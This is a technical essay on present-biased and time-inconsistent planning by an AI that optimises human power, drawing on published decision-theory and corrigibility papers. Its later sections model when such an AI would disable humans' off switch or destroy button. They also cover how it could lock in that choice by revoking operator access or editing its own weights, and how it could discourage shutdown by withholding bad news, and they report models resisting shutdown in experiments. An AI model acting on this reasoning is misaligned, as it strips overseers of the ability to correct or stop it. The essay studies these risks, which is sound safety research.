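The AI predicts that it would not hand over in period 3, so it hands over in period 2, and people lose 5 units. Its forecasts are also correct. If the operators ask in period 1 when the handover will happen, it answers period 2 and hands over then. The eight operators who keep the announced period free therefore lose 2 units once instead of twice.

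### A limit on losses

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, show that the damage a sophisticated planner can do by postponing is limited. They describe a task as a network of steps, each with a cost, leading to a goal that the agent must reach. With δ = 1, the agent's total cost is at most 1/β times that of the lowest-cost route. With β = ½, people could therefore lose at most 6 units in the handover. The 1/β limit does not depend on the number of steps, whereas a naive planner's cost can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

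The proof works backwards from the goal:

1. One step from the goal, the agent has no choice to make, so the limit holds.
2. Suppose the limit holds from every point the agent could reach next. If the agent took the first step of the cheapest route, the rest of its journey would then cost at most 1/β times the cheapest remainder.
3. The agent compares steps by dividing the immediate cost by β and adding the actual cost of everything that follows. For the first step of the cheapest route, this sum is at most 1/β times the cost of the whole route.
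4. The agent picks the step with the lowest sum. Its actual cost is no higher than that sum, since dividing by β only makes the immediate cost look larger.

The sophisticated planner can still do worse than the naive one. Suppose people lose 10 units if the AI prepares a handover now, then 1 more if it completes the handover in the next period or 1.9 more if it waits until the period after. If it skips the preparation and hands over later, they lose 21.8. With β = ½, the naive planner compares a weighted loss of 10.5 with preparation to 10.9 without, so it starts preparing. It then postpones the completion by one period, and people lose 11.9 units in all. The sophisticated planner foresees this postponement, which raises the weighted loss with preparation to 10.95. It therefore skips the preparation, and people lose 21.8 units. Kleinberg and colleagues use this pattern to show that the total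 loss under a sophisticated planner can be up to almost 1/β times the loss under a naive one.

The limit holds only if the AI also knows how biased it is. Suppose the loss from a handover starts at 1 unit and grows by 90% per period. The AI's true β is 0.5, but it believes it will use 0.6 in later decisions. It therefore expects to hand over in the next period, because at β = 0.6 a further delay would look worse than acting. At its true β, the weighted loss from waiting until then is 0.95, compared with 1 for acting now, so it waits. It repeats this mistake every period. After nine postponements the loss is about 323 units, whereas an AI that knew its true β would lose at most 2.

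Kleinberg and colleagues prove that such optimism can lead to losses as large as those from complete naivety. If the AI instead overestimates its bias, its loss is at most 1 divided by the β it believes it has. For tasks with immediate losses, a designer who is unsure of an AI's bias should therefore have it assume too much bias rather than too little.

### When correct prediction makes things worse

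That guarantee does not hold when acting brings an immediate gain. For example, the fuel reserve that the naive planner used one period too soon offers gains of 3, 5, 8 and 13 units in periods 1 to 4. In period 4, a sophisticated planner would take the 13. In period 3, it would take the 8, because the 13 counts only as 6.5. In period 2, it knows that waiting would lead to the 8, which counts as 4, so it would take the 5. In period 1, waiting would lead to the 5, which counts as 2.5, so it takes the 3.

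| | Naive | Sophisticated | Bound at period 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover: units people lose | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| Fuel reserve: units people gain | 8 | 3 | 13 |

The naive planner does better with the fuel because it wrongly believes it will hold out for the 13, so it waits until period 3. The sophisticated planner correctly expects to give in later, so it has less reason to wait now.

The gap can grow much larger with more periods. If the gain starts at 1 unit and grows by 90% per period over ten periods, the last option is worth 323 units. The naive planner takes 170 units in the ninth period, while the sophisticated planner takes 1 unit in the first. Kleinberg and colleagues show that O'Donoghue and Rabin's limit on the naive planner's loss also holds in tasks with many steps. They also show that a sophisticated planner's share of the best possible reward can shrink exponentially as the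 task gets longer.

Removing an option can leave people better off. If the AI cannot use the fuel in period 3, it waits in period 1, when it compares 3 with 6.5, and again in period 2, when it compares 5 with 6.5. People then gain 13 units instead of 3. Operators who want a sophisticated AI to save a resource could therefore forbid its use just before the best date, but they would have to know which opportunity starts the chain of early choices.

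Making a task more worthwhile can also backfire. In an example adapted from Kleinberg and colleagues, preparing a handover costs an AI 3 units. Completing it costs another 3 in the next period, or 5 one period later. The gain comes after the handover is complete, and β is ½.

- If the gain is 9.5, the AI would not complete the handover at the last opportunity, since a cost of 5 exceeds a weighted gain of 4.75. It would therefore complete it at the earlier one. In the first period, it expects a weighted cost of 4.5 against a gain of 4.75, so it starts.
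- If the gain is 10.5, the AI would complete the handover at the last opportunity, so it would postpone at the earlier one. The weighted cost rises to 5.5 against a gain of 5.25, and the AI never starts.
- If the gain is 11.5, it starts again, although it will complete the handover late.

People who raised the benefit of a handover from 9.5 to 10.5 units to encourage the AI would therefore prevent the handover. However, a sophisticated planner never begins a task that it will later abandon, whereas the naive planner trained the operators and then kept postponing the transfer.

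Lattimore and Hutter use a similar effect to prove that maximising with a single list of weights cannot always reproduce a sophisticated planner's choices. In their three-step example, the first player takes a reward of 4 because the second player would choose the quick reward of 3. If the quick reward were 1, the second player would choose the slower pair, so the first player would move on. An agent with one fixed list of weights would never turn down a route because a later reward on it had increased.

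### Equilibrium policies

Backward induction produces a policy that is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In every state at every date, no player can do better, judged by its own weights, by changing only its own action while later players follow the policy. This condition also covers states that the AI never reaches. In the handover, the AI hands over in period 2, but the policy must still specify that it would wait in period 3, because the choice in period 2 depends on what the AI would do in period 3.

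Lattimore and Hutter show that if the weights are consistent, the best plan, the naive planner's behaviour and any equilibrium policy all have the same value.

Backward induction has to start from a last date. Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 18 shows that an equilibrium policy exists even without one, whatever list of weights the agent uses at each date. The theorem assumes that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the value still to come shrinks towards zero as the agent looks further ahead. The last condition holds if the weights have a finite sum. Hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + t) have an infinite sum, so they meet the condition only in an environment where the rewards themselves fade.

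Lattimore and Hutter prove the theorem by setting all rewards after some date to zero and finding an equilibrium by backward induction. They repeat this with later and later cutoffs. Because there are finitely many actions, some sequence of these policies matches on more and more of the early dates and so converges to a policy for the whole future. That policy is an equilibrium in the original environment because rewards beyond a distant cutoff hardly affect any player's choice.

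An agent can have more than one equilibrium policy. Lattimore and Hutter return to the agent that counts only the current step and the next, and can collect 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. It has exactly two equilibrium policies, which are to collect at every odd step or at every even step. Under both, the agent collects exactly when it predicts that it would wait at the next step. It receives 1/2 at the first step or 2/3 at the second, whereas a naive agent would wait forever. If the reward is the release of a tool that keeps improving, people get the tool early under either policy, but the weights alone do not determine at which step.

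Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player could choose between the two policies and would pick the one that collects 2/3 at step 2. But the second player could reason the same way at step 2 and prefer the policy that collects at odd steps, because it would then get 3/4 at step 3. If every player could select its favourite equilibrium, the agent would again postpone forever. Sophisticated planning therefore works here only if all the players expect the same equilibrium and keep to it. Lattimore and Hutter see the problem of choosing an equilibrium as a further reason to use consistent weights.

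With a last date and no ties, backward induction gives a single answer, though it may depend heavily on the last date. Consider the optional handover that loses 3 units immediately and adds 1 unit in each later period, with β = ½, δ = 1 and 100 periods. Period 94 is the last in which the weighted later gains make up for the immediate loss. In periods 93 and 92 the AI would wait for period 94. In period 91 it is indifferent, and if it acts when indifferent, the pattern repeats every three periods back to period 1. It therefore hands over in period 1 and people gain 96 units, while the naive planner never hands over. With 101 periods the AI would hand over in period 2, and with 102 in period 3. These delays are short, but operators who were wrong about the end date by one period would predict the wrong handover date.

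### Finding an equilibrium policy

Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, propose an algorithm called backward policy iteration for problems with a last date:

1. Start with any policy.
2. At the last date, compute the value of every action in every state. Change the policy in a state only if some other action is strictly better.
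3. Move back one date and do the same, using that date's weights and the updated policy for all later dates.
4. After reaching the first date, sweep through all the dates again, and stop when a full sweep changes nothing.

Standard policy iteration, a common method in reinforcement learning, relies on improvements at later dates also being improvements for earlier ones. That fails here because an action that is better for the AI in period 3 of the handover can be worse by the weights of period 1. Lesmana and Pun therefore measure progress from the last date backwards, so that an improvement for a later player always takes priority. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the algorithm stops after finitely many sweeps and produces an equilibrium policy. One sweep is enough if the algorithm always switches to the best action rather than to any better one.

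The exact algorithm has to evaluate every state and action, which is impractical in a large world. Lesmana and Pun also derive two versions that learn from simulated experience. They test these versions on a portfolio problem in which the inconsistency comes from a penalty on the variance of returns, so the results do not directly show how well the method would handle hyperbolic weights on human power.

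They favour equilibrium policies for an AI that acts on a person's behalf and must keep re-evaluating its plan as circumstances change. The plan that is best from the starting date can also be harder to compute, because dynamic programming no longer finds it.

A naive planner can also become sophisticated by learning from its past decisions. In *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, Hu and Zhou (2024) let a naive agent face the same problem repeatedly. After each round, the agent assumes that its later decisions will match those it just observed, and picks its best action at each date given those decisions. If the problem ends T periods after it starts, the agent reaches the sophisticated policy in at most T − 1 rounds, because each round corrects the decision for at least one more date, working backwards from the end.

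The four-period examples have T = 3, so two rounds are enough. The table shows what happens to people along the way.

| Rounds | Handover in period | Units people lose | Fuel used in period | Units people gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

After one round, the AI expects that any delay in the handover will last until period 4, so it hands over at once and people lose only 3 units. This is too pessimistic, and in the second round the AI discovers that it would hand over in period 2. It therefore waits, and people lose 5 units. In the fuel case, each round makes the outcome worse. Operators who stopped the procedure as soon as results improved would keep the one-round AI for the handover, although its beliefs about its own behaviour are still false.

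Hu and Zhou measure an agent's inconsistency by the number of rounds it needs. In a five-period gambling example, where the inconsistency comes from distorted probabilities instead of time weights, the agent needs two rounds with strong distortion and one with mild distortion. Their formula for rewards that grow by a constant factor seems to give one round too many. For growth similar to the fuel example's, it gives three rounds, which is more than their maximum of T − 1.

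The number of rounds is also a poor guide to how much people are harmed. The handover and fuel cases both take two rounds, but one AI ends up better for people than it began and the other worse.

### Heitzig and Potham's robot

Heitzig and Potham's equations make their robot a sophisticated planner, although the paper does not present it as one. The equations calculate a person's capability C and long-term power L from averages that use the robot's actual policy, and that policy in each state depends on L in the states that could follow.

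The robot works backwards from the final states. In each state, it first sets the probabilities of its actions, then uses them to compute capability, power and L there. When it evaluates a state, it therefore already has its policy for all later states.

Suppose that just before the end, the robot can lead one person to a final state with four attainable goals or to a final state with two. With ξ and η both 1, these states score −0.25 and −0.5. If the parameter β_r, which sets how strongly the robot favours better actions, is 1, the robot chooses the four-goal state with probability 2/3. One period earlier, it predicts an expected score of −0.33. A planner that wrongly assumed it would always take the best action would predict −0.25.

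With exponential weights, ρ = 1 and power scores that do not depend on later policy, the robot has no time inconsistency to predict. The earlier service example is different, because the prospect of the service adds 1 unit at each of dates 0, 1 and 2, but providing it subtracts 2 units at date 3. A robot that always takes the best action foresees that it will not provide the service, so it does not credit people with that prospect. It avoids the naive planner's false measurement but gives up a plan worth 1.25 units at date 0, because it cannot rely on itself to follow through.

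Inconsistency can also enter through ρ, the parameter that penalises uncertainty, if it differs from 1. In an example derived from Heitzig and Potham's formula, ρ = 2, γ_r = 0.9, and a person can attain two goals today. Tomorrow the robot will choose between two goals for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of eight goals and a 30% chance of one. The robot minimises the expected square of the summed scores. Evaluated today, this is 0.90 for the certain option and 0.85 for the gamble, so the gamble is better. Evaluated tomorrow, when the sum no longer includes today's score, it is 0.25 for the certain option and 0.31 for the gamble, so the ranking reverses even though the weights are exponential. The robot still predicts its later choice correctly, because L uses the policy it will actually follow.

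A designer giving this robot present-biased weights would have to decide which state to measure distance from. The robot compares actions only by the long-term power of the states they lead to. If the next state counts as the present, the robot is biased in the same way as the AI in the handover. If distance starts from the state in which the robot decides, every state it compares carries the factor β, which cancels out, and the robot behaves as if its weights were exponential with factor δ. Hyperbolic weights do not reduce to exponential ones in this way, because the ratio between successive weights keeps changing after the first step.

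## Whether humans keep a working off switch under each planning rule

A right to cancel an AI's commitments does little for people if they cannot stop the AI itself. An AI that plans for human power has a reason to leave people an off switch, because the switch gives them one more option. It also has a reason to disable the switch, because people who use it lose the AI's help. The option adds to their power now, while losing the help would reduce their power later, so whether the AI keeps the switch working can depend on how much weight it gives future power.

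### Pausing and destroying under exponential weights

Heitzig and Potham analyse this trade-off in their Proposition 10. One person can attain y goals while the robot is active, but only x while it is paused or after it is destroyed. The robot can give the person a working pause button, which adds one goal, give them working pause and destroy buttons, which add two, or disable both. It expects the person to have it paused in any given period with probability p and to destroy it with probability q, if the buttons allow it. The robot can become active again after a pause but not after being destroyed. It has exponential weights and always takes the best action, and ρ is 1.

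For most values of these parameters, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. It disables the pause button too if p, q or the gap between y and x is too large. In the numerical case, where y is 100, x is 90 and γ_r is 0.99, the robot allows pausing as long as p is below about 1/11. Solving the same equations with p = 0.01 and with ξ and η both 1 gives a much stricter limit for destruction, with the robot leaving the destroy button working only if q is below about 0.0008.

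The result also depends on how much the person needs the robot. With p = 0.01, the equations imply that the robot disables even the pause button if the person could attain fewer than about 49 of the 100 goals alone. The people who depend most on the robot are therefore the most likely to lose the ability to pause it. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version puts this limit at about 1, which does not fit the later equations. Its other figure does fit them. With q = 0.001, the robot leaves both buttons working only if the person could attain at least 92 goals without it.

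The 2025 version applies the same reasoning to a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. Having the pill adds a goal with value v, between 0 and 1. If the person can otherwise attain 100 goals, the robot provides the pill only if their chance of taking it in any period is below about v in a million. The threshold is this low because the pill adds only a small option, while the coma is a permanent loss and the robot gives the future high weight.

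A mismatch in units limits what the proposition shows about a real system. The 2026 paper describes x and y as power in bits, but its proof treats them as numbers of goals, as the 2025 version does explicitly. If x and y were 90 and 100 bits, losing the robot's help would divide the number of attainable goals by about 1,000, and the robot would allow pausing only if p were below about 0.1%.

The proposition also assumes a robot that always takes the best action, whereas Heitzig and Potham recommend one that randomises. With p and q both 0.01, the choice of buttons in any one period changes long-term value by only about 0.1%, so at β_r = 5, the setting in their grid-world test, the robot would choose each of the three options about a third of the time. It would often leave the destroy button working, but would also often disable the pause button.

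### A simpler switch with present-biased weights

The following model is a derivation, not a published result. An AI's help adds 10 units to the power score in every period. At the start of each period, the AI decides whether the off switch will work. A working switch adds 1 unit in that period, but there is a 1% chance that people press it, which ends the help permanently from the next period. The weights are present-biased with δ = 0.95.

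When the AI evaluates a working switch in some future period, β cancels out of the comparison. A press would end help worth 10 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 190 units, so a 1% chance of a press means an expected loss of 1.9 units. Keeping the switch working gains only 1 unit, so the AI plans to disable it.

The gain counts in full in the current period, while the loss is still in the future. With β = ½, the loss is discounted to 0.95 units, so the AI leaves the switch working today. The table shows the outcome under each planning rule. Its last column sums the expected units, weighted by 0.95^t without β.

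| Planner | Plan in period 1 | What the AI does | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, β = ½ | Working now, disabled from period 2 | Leaves it working in every period | 184.9 |
| Sophisticated, β = ½ | Working in every period | Follows the plan | 184.9 |
| Precommitting, β = ½ | Working now, disabled from period 2 | Follows the plan | 199.1 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | Disabled in every period | Follows the plan | 200.0 |

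The naive planner always intends to disable the switch tomorrow and never does. If operators asked about its plans, it would raise the same false alarm every period. The sophisticated planner expects to leave the switch working and does. It puts today's loss at 0.88 units instead of 0.95, because later presses may end the help anyway.

On the switch's last safe day, a planner that can bind its later decisions leaves the switch working but makes sure that it stops working the next day. This ability is worth 7.1 units to a sophisticated planner with β = ½, about seven times what a working switch adds in a period. The planner would accept an immediate loss of up to 7.1 units of human power to be able to bind itself.

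People do worse by the AI's own long-run measure when they keep the switch, because in the model every press is a mistake and the switch's only benefit is the option it adds.

The sophisticated planner's good behaviour also depends on being able to set the switch afresh in each period, as Heitzig and Potham's robot can. If disabling the switch is permanent, doing so is itself a precommitment. Judged in the current period, disabling it at once is worth 105.00 units, waiting one period first is worth 105.05, and waiting two is worth 104.63. The sophisticated planner therefore accepts a delay of one period but not two, so it disables the switch in the first or second period, and only the naive planner still puts it off forever.

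### How little it takes to lose the switch

A pressing probability of 1% is near the edge of the range where present bias makes a difference. The table shows what each planner does at different probabilities. The AI can again reset the switch in each period, and everything else is unchanged.

| Chance of a press per period | Exponential | Naive | Sophisticated | Precommitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
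| 0.5% | Working | Working | Working | Working |
| 1.0% | Disabled | Working | Working | Disabled from period 2 |
| 1.1% | Disabled | Disabled | Working or disabled | Disabled |
| 1.2% | Disabled | Disabled | Disabled | Disabled |

At 1.1%, the sophisticated planner's choice depends on what it expects to do later. If it expects to leave the switch working, the future help is less certain and the planner would lose less than 1 unit from a press today, so it leaves the switch working now. If it expects to disable the switch later, the loss rises above 1 unit and it disables the switch now. If the model has a last period, the planner ends up leaving the switch working, because little help is left to lose near the end.

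The switch also survives only if the bias is strong. At a pressing probability of 1%, the naive planner disables the switch at once if β is above 0.53. For the sophisticated planner, a working switch is no longer a possible outcome once β passes 0.57. More useful help has the same effect as a weaker bias. With β = ½, raising the value of the help from 10 to 11 units per period brings today's loss to 1.045 units, and the naive planner disables the switch. Upgrading the AI could therefore leave people without a working switch even if nobody changed how it weighs the future.

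Patience matters even more. With δ = 0.99, a 1% chance of losing the help amounts to a loss of 9.9 units, and β would have to be below about 0.1 for the AI to keep the switch working. With δ = 0.9, the loss is only 0.9 units without present bias, so an AI with exponential weights leaves the switch working and never plans to disable it. In this model, the switch keeps working because the AI gives little weight to the future, and time inconsistency is only one possible reason for that.

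Hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + t) produce the same pattern if the help could last another 1,000 periods. The loss from a working switch is then about 0.65 units today and, as judged today, 1.20 in the next period, so a naive AI again plans to disable the switch in the next period but leaves it working. These weights fall so slowly that the loss keeps growing the longer the help could last. If it could last more than about 34,000 periods, the AI would disable the switch immediately.

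Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to manipulate its shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that also requires a patient agent, meaning one with a high discount factor. For any reward function that favours shutting down in an unfamiliar situation, Krakovna and Kramar construct another that favours carrying on, by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. Thorstad rejects their further assumption that training is equally likely to produce either function, because current models apply much of what they learn to new situations.

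Thornley's results do not apply directly to the AI in the switch model. As Thorstad explains, Thornley assumes that the agent correctly predicts its own next choice, which a naive planner does not do. He also assumes that the agent does not care whether anyone has tampered with the button, except for how tampering affects what happens afterwards. A human-power objective violates this assumption too, since a working switch adds to people's power while they have it. In the switch model, this added value may not be enough to make the AI keep the switch working.

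### When people press for good reasons

People may press the switch because the AI is about to do harm. Suppose one press in ten prevents 1,000 units of harm that would otherwise occur in the next period, with the AI's help continuing afterwards. Judged from a distance, a working switch gains 1.95 units per period. The loss from a press falls to 1.72 units, because the AI's help is worth less when it comes with such accidents. Every planner in the table, including the exponential one, would leave the switch working. If only one press in twenty prevents such harm, the gain is about 1.48 units and the loss 1.81, and the exponential planner disables the switch again.

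An AI may also leave the switch alone because it could be wrong, a reason that does not depend on present bias. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), an AI has an incentive to let a person switch it off because it knows that its estimate of the person's utility may be wrong. Thorstad makes a related argument that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could end in catastrophe, so an agent that takes the request seriously may prefer to stop. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

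However, the AI has to believe that people know something it does not. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result holds only for an AI that is already trying to optimise a human's utility, and getting an AI to do that is itself a hard problem. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the AI and the person each see only part of the situation, the AI may have an incentive to disable the switch even if the person is perfectly rational.

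In Proposition 10, a press carries no information, because the robot treats p and q as fixed numbers and does not model why the person presses. A designer could include those reasons in the world model. Heitzig and Potham suggest a version in which the robot assumes that, in each period, it has a small chance of becoming permanently corrupted and then working to reduce human power. If people could recognise a corrupted robot, a destroy button would protect them from it, so the robot would have a reason to leave the button working.

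This would still make the switch depend on the AI's estimate of its own faults. If one press in ten prevents a disaster but the AI estimates one in twenty, an exponential planner disables a switch it should have left working. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) objects to this kind of dependence. A shutdown button exists for cases when every other assurance has failed, including the assurance that the AI values outcomes correctly.

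### When disabling the switch pays off at once

Present bias kept the switch working because the benefit came immediately and the drawbacks came later. Often the drawbacks come first. Operators may have to stand by, run drills and slow the system down to keep a switch usable, and the main benefit may be that they can later stop a fault that would otherwise do lasting damage.

Suppose that keeping the switch working lowers the power score by 1 unit in each period. Each period also has a 1% chance of a fault that people can stop only with a working switch, and stopping it does not end the AI's help. Each fault they cannot stop lowers the score by 10 units in every later period. When the AI plans for a distant period, it weighs the 1-unit loss from keeping the switch working in that period against a later gain of 1.9 units, so it plans to keep the switch. When that period arrives, an AI with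 β = ½ still counts the full 1-unit loss but values the gain at only 0.95 units, so it disables the switch.

This model reverses all the earlier results. The exponential planner keeps the switch working. The naive planner disables it for today, intends to restore it tomorrow, and does the same in every later period. The sophisticated planner also leaves it disabled and correctly predicts that it will keep doing so. If the AI could bind its later decisions, it would still disable the switch today but would restore it from the next period on. Present bias is therefore not a dependable safeguard, since the AI disables the switch under the same weights that led it to preserve the switch in the first model. Whether present bias helps depends on when the costs and benefits occur.

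### What overseers would have to watch

Overseers could not identify which of these planners they had by checking whether the switch works today. In the first model, the switch works in every period under both the naive and sophisticated planners, although one plans to disable it and the other would give something up to disable it. Overseers would also need to see the AI's plans for later periods.

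Existing tests of language models have the same limit. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked on a list of maths problems and learned partway through that continuing would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence about catastrophic situations, partly because resistance disappeared in follow-up tests on three leading models when researchers explained how to comply or why the shutdown was necessary. The figures also come from a single interrupted task, so they do not show what a model would do about a switch it expected to face later.

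In the first model, a sophisticated planner is harmless only as long as it has no way to bind its later decisions. A scheduled job that revokes the operators' access, a permanent change to the hardware or an edit to the AI's own weights would each be enough to bind them. Finding no edits to the weights would be limited reassurance, since Miller and Yampolskiy warn that an AGI might hide its ability to make them.

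Overseers would also have to repeat their calculations whenever the AI became more useful, became more patient or began to think people were more likely to press the switch. An accident could make people readier to press it and so raise the AI's estimate just when they most needed the switch. If the estimate rose from 1% to 1.2%, every planner in the first model would disable the switch, unless the accident also convinced the AI that people had good reasons to press it.

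The AI could also leave the switch working but make people less likely to use it, for example by withholding bad news about its own performance. This need not lower the power score, because people can still press the switch even if they see no reason to. In the first model, eliminating the chance of a press for one period is worth 1.9 units to an exponential planner that leaves the switch working, and about half that to the planners with β = ½. *Corrigibility Transformation* cites a requirement by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt that addresses this problem by having the AI keep people informed enough to request a shutdown when it would benefit them. To check whether the AI meets this requirement, overseers would need information about its performance that does not come from the AI.

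If keeping the switch working has an immediate drawback, the warning sign would be a series of temporary outages. Operators would learn more from counting these outages than from asking when the switch will work again.

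## Objectives and rules that keep the plan stable

Precommitment and sophisticated planning leave the AI's shifting weights in place and work around them. A designer could instead choose weights that rank the remaining plans the same way at every date. Exponential weights do this, as do weights tied to calendar dates and personal weights that the AI carries forward. The designer could also keep the shifting weights and rely on resolute choice.

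The table sorts several kinds of weights by the three properties that Halevy separates. Stationarity concerns how a planner compares equal delays on a single day, and time invariance means that the planner applies the same rule, based on distance in time, at every date.

| Weights | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, same factor at every evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
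| Exponential, factor changes between evaluations | Yes | No | No |
| Hyperbolic, measured from the present | No | Yes | No |
| Hyperbolic, tied to calendar dates | No | No | Yes |
| Personal factors, equal shares at every evaluation | No | Yes | No |
| Personal factors, shares carried forward | No | No | Yes |

Any two of the properties imply the third, so no row has exactly two. Suppose that on Monday an AI prefers a larger gain on Friday to a smaller one on Thursday. If its weights are time-invariant, then on Tuesday it prefers the larger gain on Saturday to the smaller one on Friday. If they are also stationary, moving both gains a day earlier makes no difference, so on Tuesday it still prefers the larger gain on Friday to the smaller one on Thursday. A designer who wants consistent plans without stationary weights must therefore also give up time invariance.

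The second row is easy to overlook. Halevy asked 117 students to choose between $100 immediately and another sum a week later, and between $100 in four weeks and another sum a week after that. Four weeks later they faced the second choice again, with the $100 now available immediately. By then, 61 of them had changed the sum they required for waiting, and 25 of those 61 had made stationary choices on the first day. Only three of the 117 fitted the standard account, in which a person applies the same present-biased rule each time. Halevy suggests that some students may have been short of cash on one of the two days.

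An AI with exponential weights could change in a similar way if its developers altered γ_r. In the fuel example, where waiting until date 12 brings 1.5 times the gain of acting at date 10, the AI waits as long as γ_r is above about 0.82. If an update at date 10 lowered γ_r from 0.9 to 0.8, the AI would abandon its plan to wait, even though its weights were exponential before and after the update.

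### What forces exponential weights

Heitzig and Potham do not assume exponential weights. They derive them from axioms about how a sequence of values of P, the aggregate power in each period, should combine into one number. The steps that matter for the weights are these:

1. The result depends only on the sequence of values, and it rises continuously with each of them. If two sequences have the same value at some date, that value does not affect which sequence ranks higher. A theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu then implies that the AI ranks sequences by a sum with one term per date. This property is called separability, and it still allows any weights, including hyperbolic ones.
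2. Adding a final period in which everyone has unlimited power changes nothing. The terms therefore cannot depend on how many periods the world will last.
3. Putting the same extra period in front of two sequences does not change their ranking. This is prefix independence. It pushes every value one date further away, so the terms for dates 1, 2 and 3 have to rank sequences exactly as those for dates 0, 1 and 2 do. By a result of the economist Tjalling Koopmans from 1960, each date's term must then be a fixed multiple γ_r of the term before it, apart from constants that do not affect the ranking.
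4. Moving power to an earlier date is an improvement, so γ_r is below 1.

Hyperbolic weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.33 fail at step 3. Suppose the AI can raise the power score by 0.6 units now or by 1 unit in the next period. It takes the 0.6 because the later gain counts as only 0.5. If both options are delayed by one period, the gains count as 0.30 and 0.33, so it prefers to wait for the larger one. This kind of reversal is possible whenever the ratio between neighbouring weights changes, so the ratio has to be constant.

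Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, sorts Koopmans's axioms into independence, stationarity and a group of technical conditions. Independence corresponds to the second half of step 1 and stationarity to step 3. Of the two, only stationarity matters for keeping to a plan. For example, an AI could let its discount factor depend on the current power score. Its objective would no longer be a simple weighted sum, but adding the same first period to two plans would still not change how it ranked them. If the AI applied the same formula at every date, it would keep to its plans.

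Prefix independence concerns one ranking made at one date. Millner and Heal quote a warning from a 1964 paper by Koopmans and two colleagues that stationarity does not imply the agent will use the same ranking one period later. Heitzig and Potham's robot does use the same ranking, unless someone changes γ_r.

Exponential weights let the designer choose only one number, the discount factor. Hyperbolic weights can fall from 1 to 0.5 after one period and still be 0.09 after ten. An exponential factor of 0.5 matches the first value but gives only 0.001 after ten periods, while a factor of 0.79 roughly matches the second but gives 0.79 after one period instead of 0.5. With a yearly factor of 0.99, human power 500 years from now gets less than 1% of the weight of human power today. Using one factor for everyone also overrides any differences between people's own discount factors, which is the conflict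 Jackson and Yariv identified.

Exponential weights also rule out giving a particular date special importance. Schwarz's essay *Time consistency and stationarity* gives the example of someone who wants wine on day 10 and never changes their mind. A designer might similarly want people's power to count double during an election. Prefix independence doesn't allow this, so the designer would have to represent the election through the goals that enter the power score.

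### Why uncertainty has to enter linearly

The parameter ρ determines how the robot handles uncertainty, which the axioms about dates leave open. With ρ = 1, the robot minimises the average of the discounted sum of the terms 2^(−ηP), which measure disempowerment. With ρ = 2, it minimises the average of that sum's square, which penalises very bad futures more heavily.

The reversal derived earlier for ρ = 2 involved a gamble over how many goals one person could attain. A simpler example shows what causes it. Suppose the disempowerment term in the first period is 10, which is the term for ten people who can each attain a single goal when ξ and η are both 1. In the next period, the robot can choose either a guaranteed term of 4 or a gamble with equal chances of 0.1 and 7. With γ_r = 0.9, the values are as follows.

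| Date of evaluation | Certain 4 | Even chance of 0.1 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| First period | (10 + 3.6)² = 185.0 | ½ × 10.09² + ½ × 16.3² = 183.7 |
| Second period | 4² = 16 | ½ × 0.1² + ½ × 7² = 24.5 |

In the first period the robot plans to take the gamble because it is the better option, but in the second period the certain option is better, so the robot abandons the plan. This happens even though the probabilities are unchanged and the weights are exponential.

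The cause is the 10, which drops out of the sum once the first period has passed. If the first term is a and the uncertain next term is X, the robot minimises

a² + 1.8a × E[X] + 0.81 × E[X²]

The gamble has a lower average (3.55 instead of 4) but a higher average square. The average is multiplied by a, so it matters more when a is large, and the gamble is better when a is above about 8.5. In the second period a is effectively 0, so only the average square counts.

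With ρ = 1, the first term adds the same amount to both options, so it does not affect the choice. The averages are 13.2 for the gamble and 13.6 for the certain option in the first period, and 3.55 and 4 in the second, so the robot takes the gamble as planned. Other values of ρ cause no reversals when the future is certain, because raising a single known sum to a positive power does not change the ranking. Under uncertainty, they can cause reversals however carefully the designer chooses the weights.

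Restricting ρ to 1 still leaves the robot with some caution, because the term 2^(−ηP) already penalises uncertainty about power in bits. With η = 1 and ρ = 1, a certain 2 bits gives a term of 0.25, while an even chance of 1 bit or 3 bits gives an average of 0.31, so the robot prefers the certain 2 bits.

A designer who wanted to keep ρ = 2 could have the robot keep past terms in the sum, with discounting still measured from the start of the plan. The 10 would then still count in the second period, and the robot would take the gamble as planned. But the worse off people had been in the past, the more willing the robot would be to gamble with their remaining power, which is hard to defend for an objective meant to protect people from disempowerment.

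### Calendar weights and their start date

An AI that keeps its first list of weights is consistent, by Theorem 13. Lattimore and Hutter add that a designer can build every consistent set of weights this way, apart from rescaling. A designer who wants a weighted sum over dates and consistent plans in every environment can therefore use only exponential weights or calendar weights.

The designer has to pick a start date, and the choice can change what the AI does. Suppose two AIs have the same design, the same information and the same people to serve. Both use weights of 1/(1 + t), with t counted from the date each was switched on, which is date 0 for one and date 10 for the other. On date 10, the older AI gives date 12 a weight of 0.85 relative to date 10, while the newer one gives it 0.33. In the fuel example, the difference in start dates alone leads the older AI to wait and the newer one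 to use the fuel at once.

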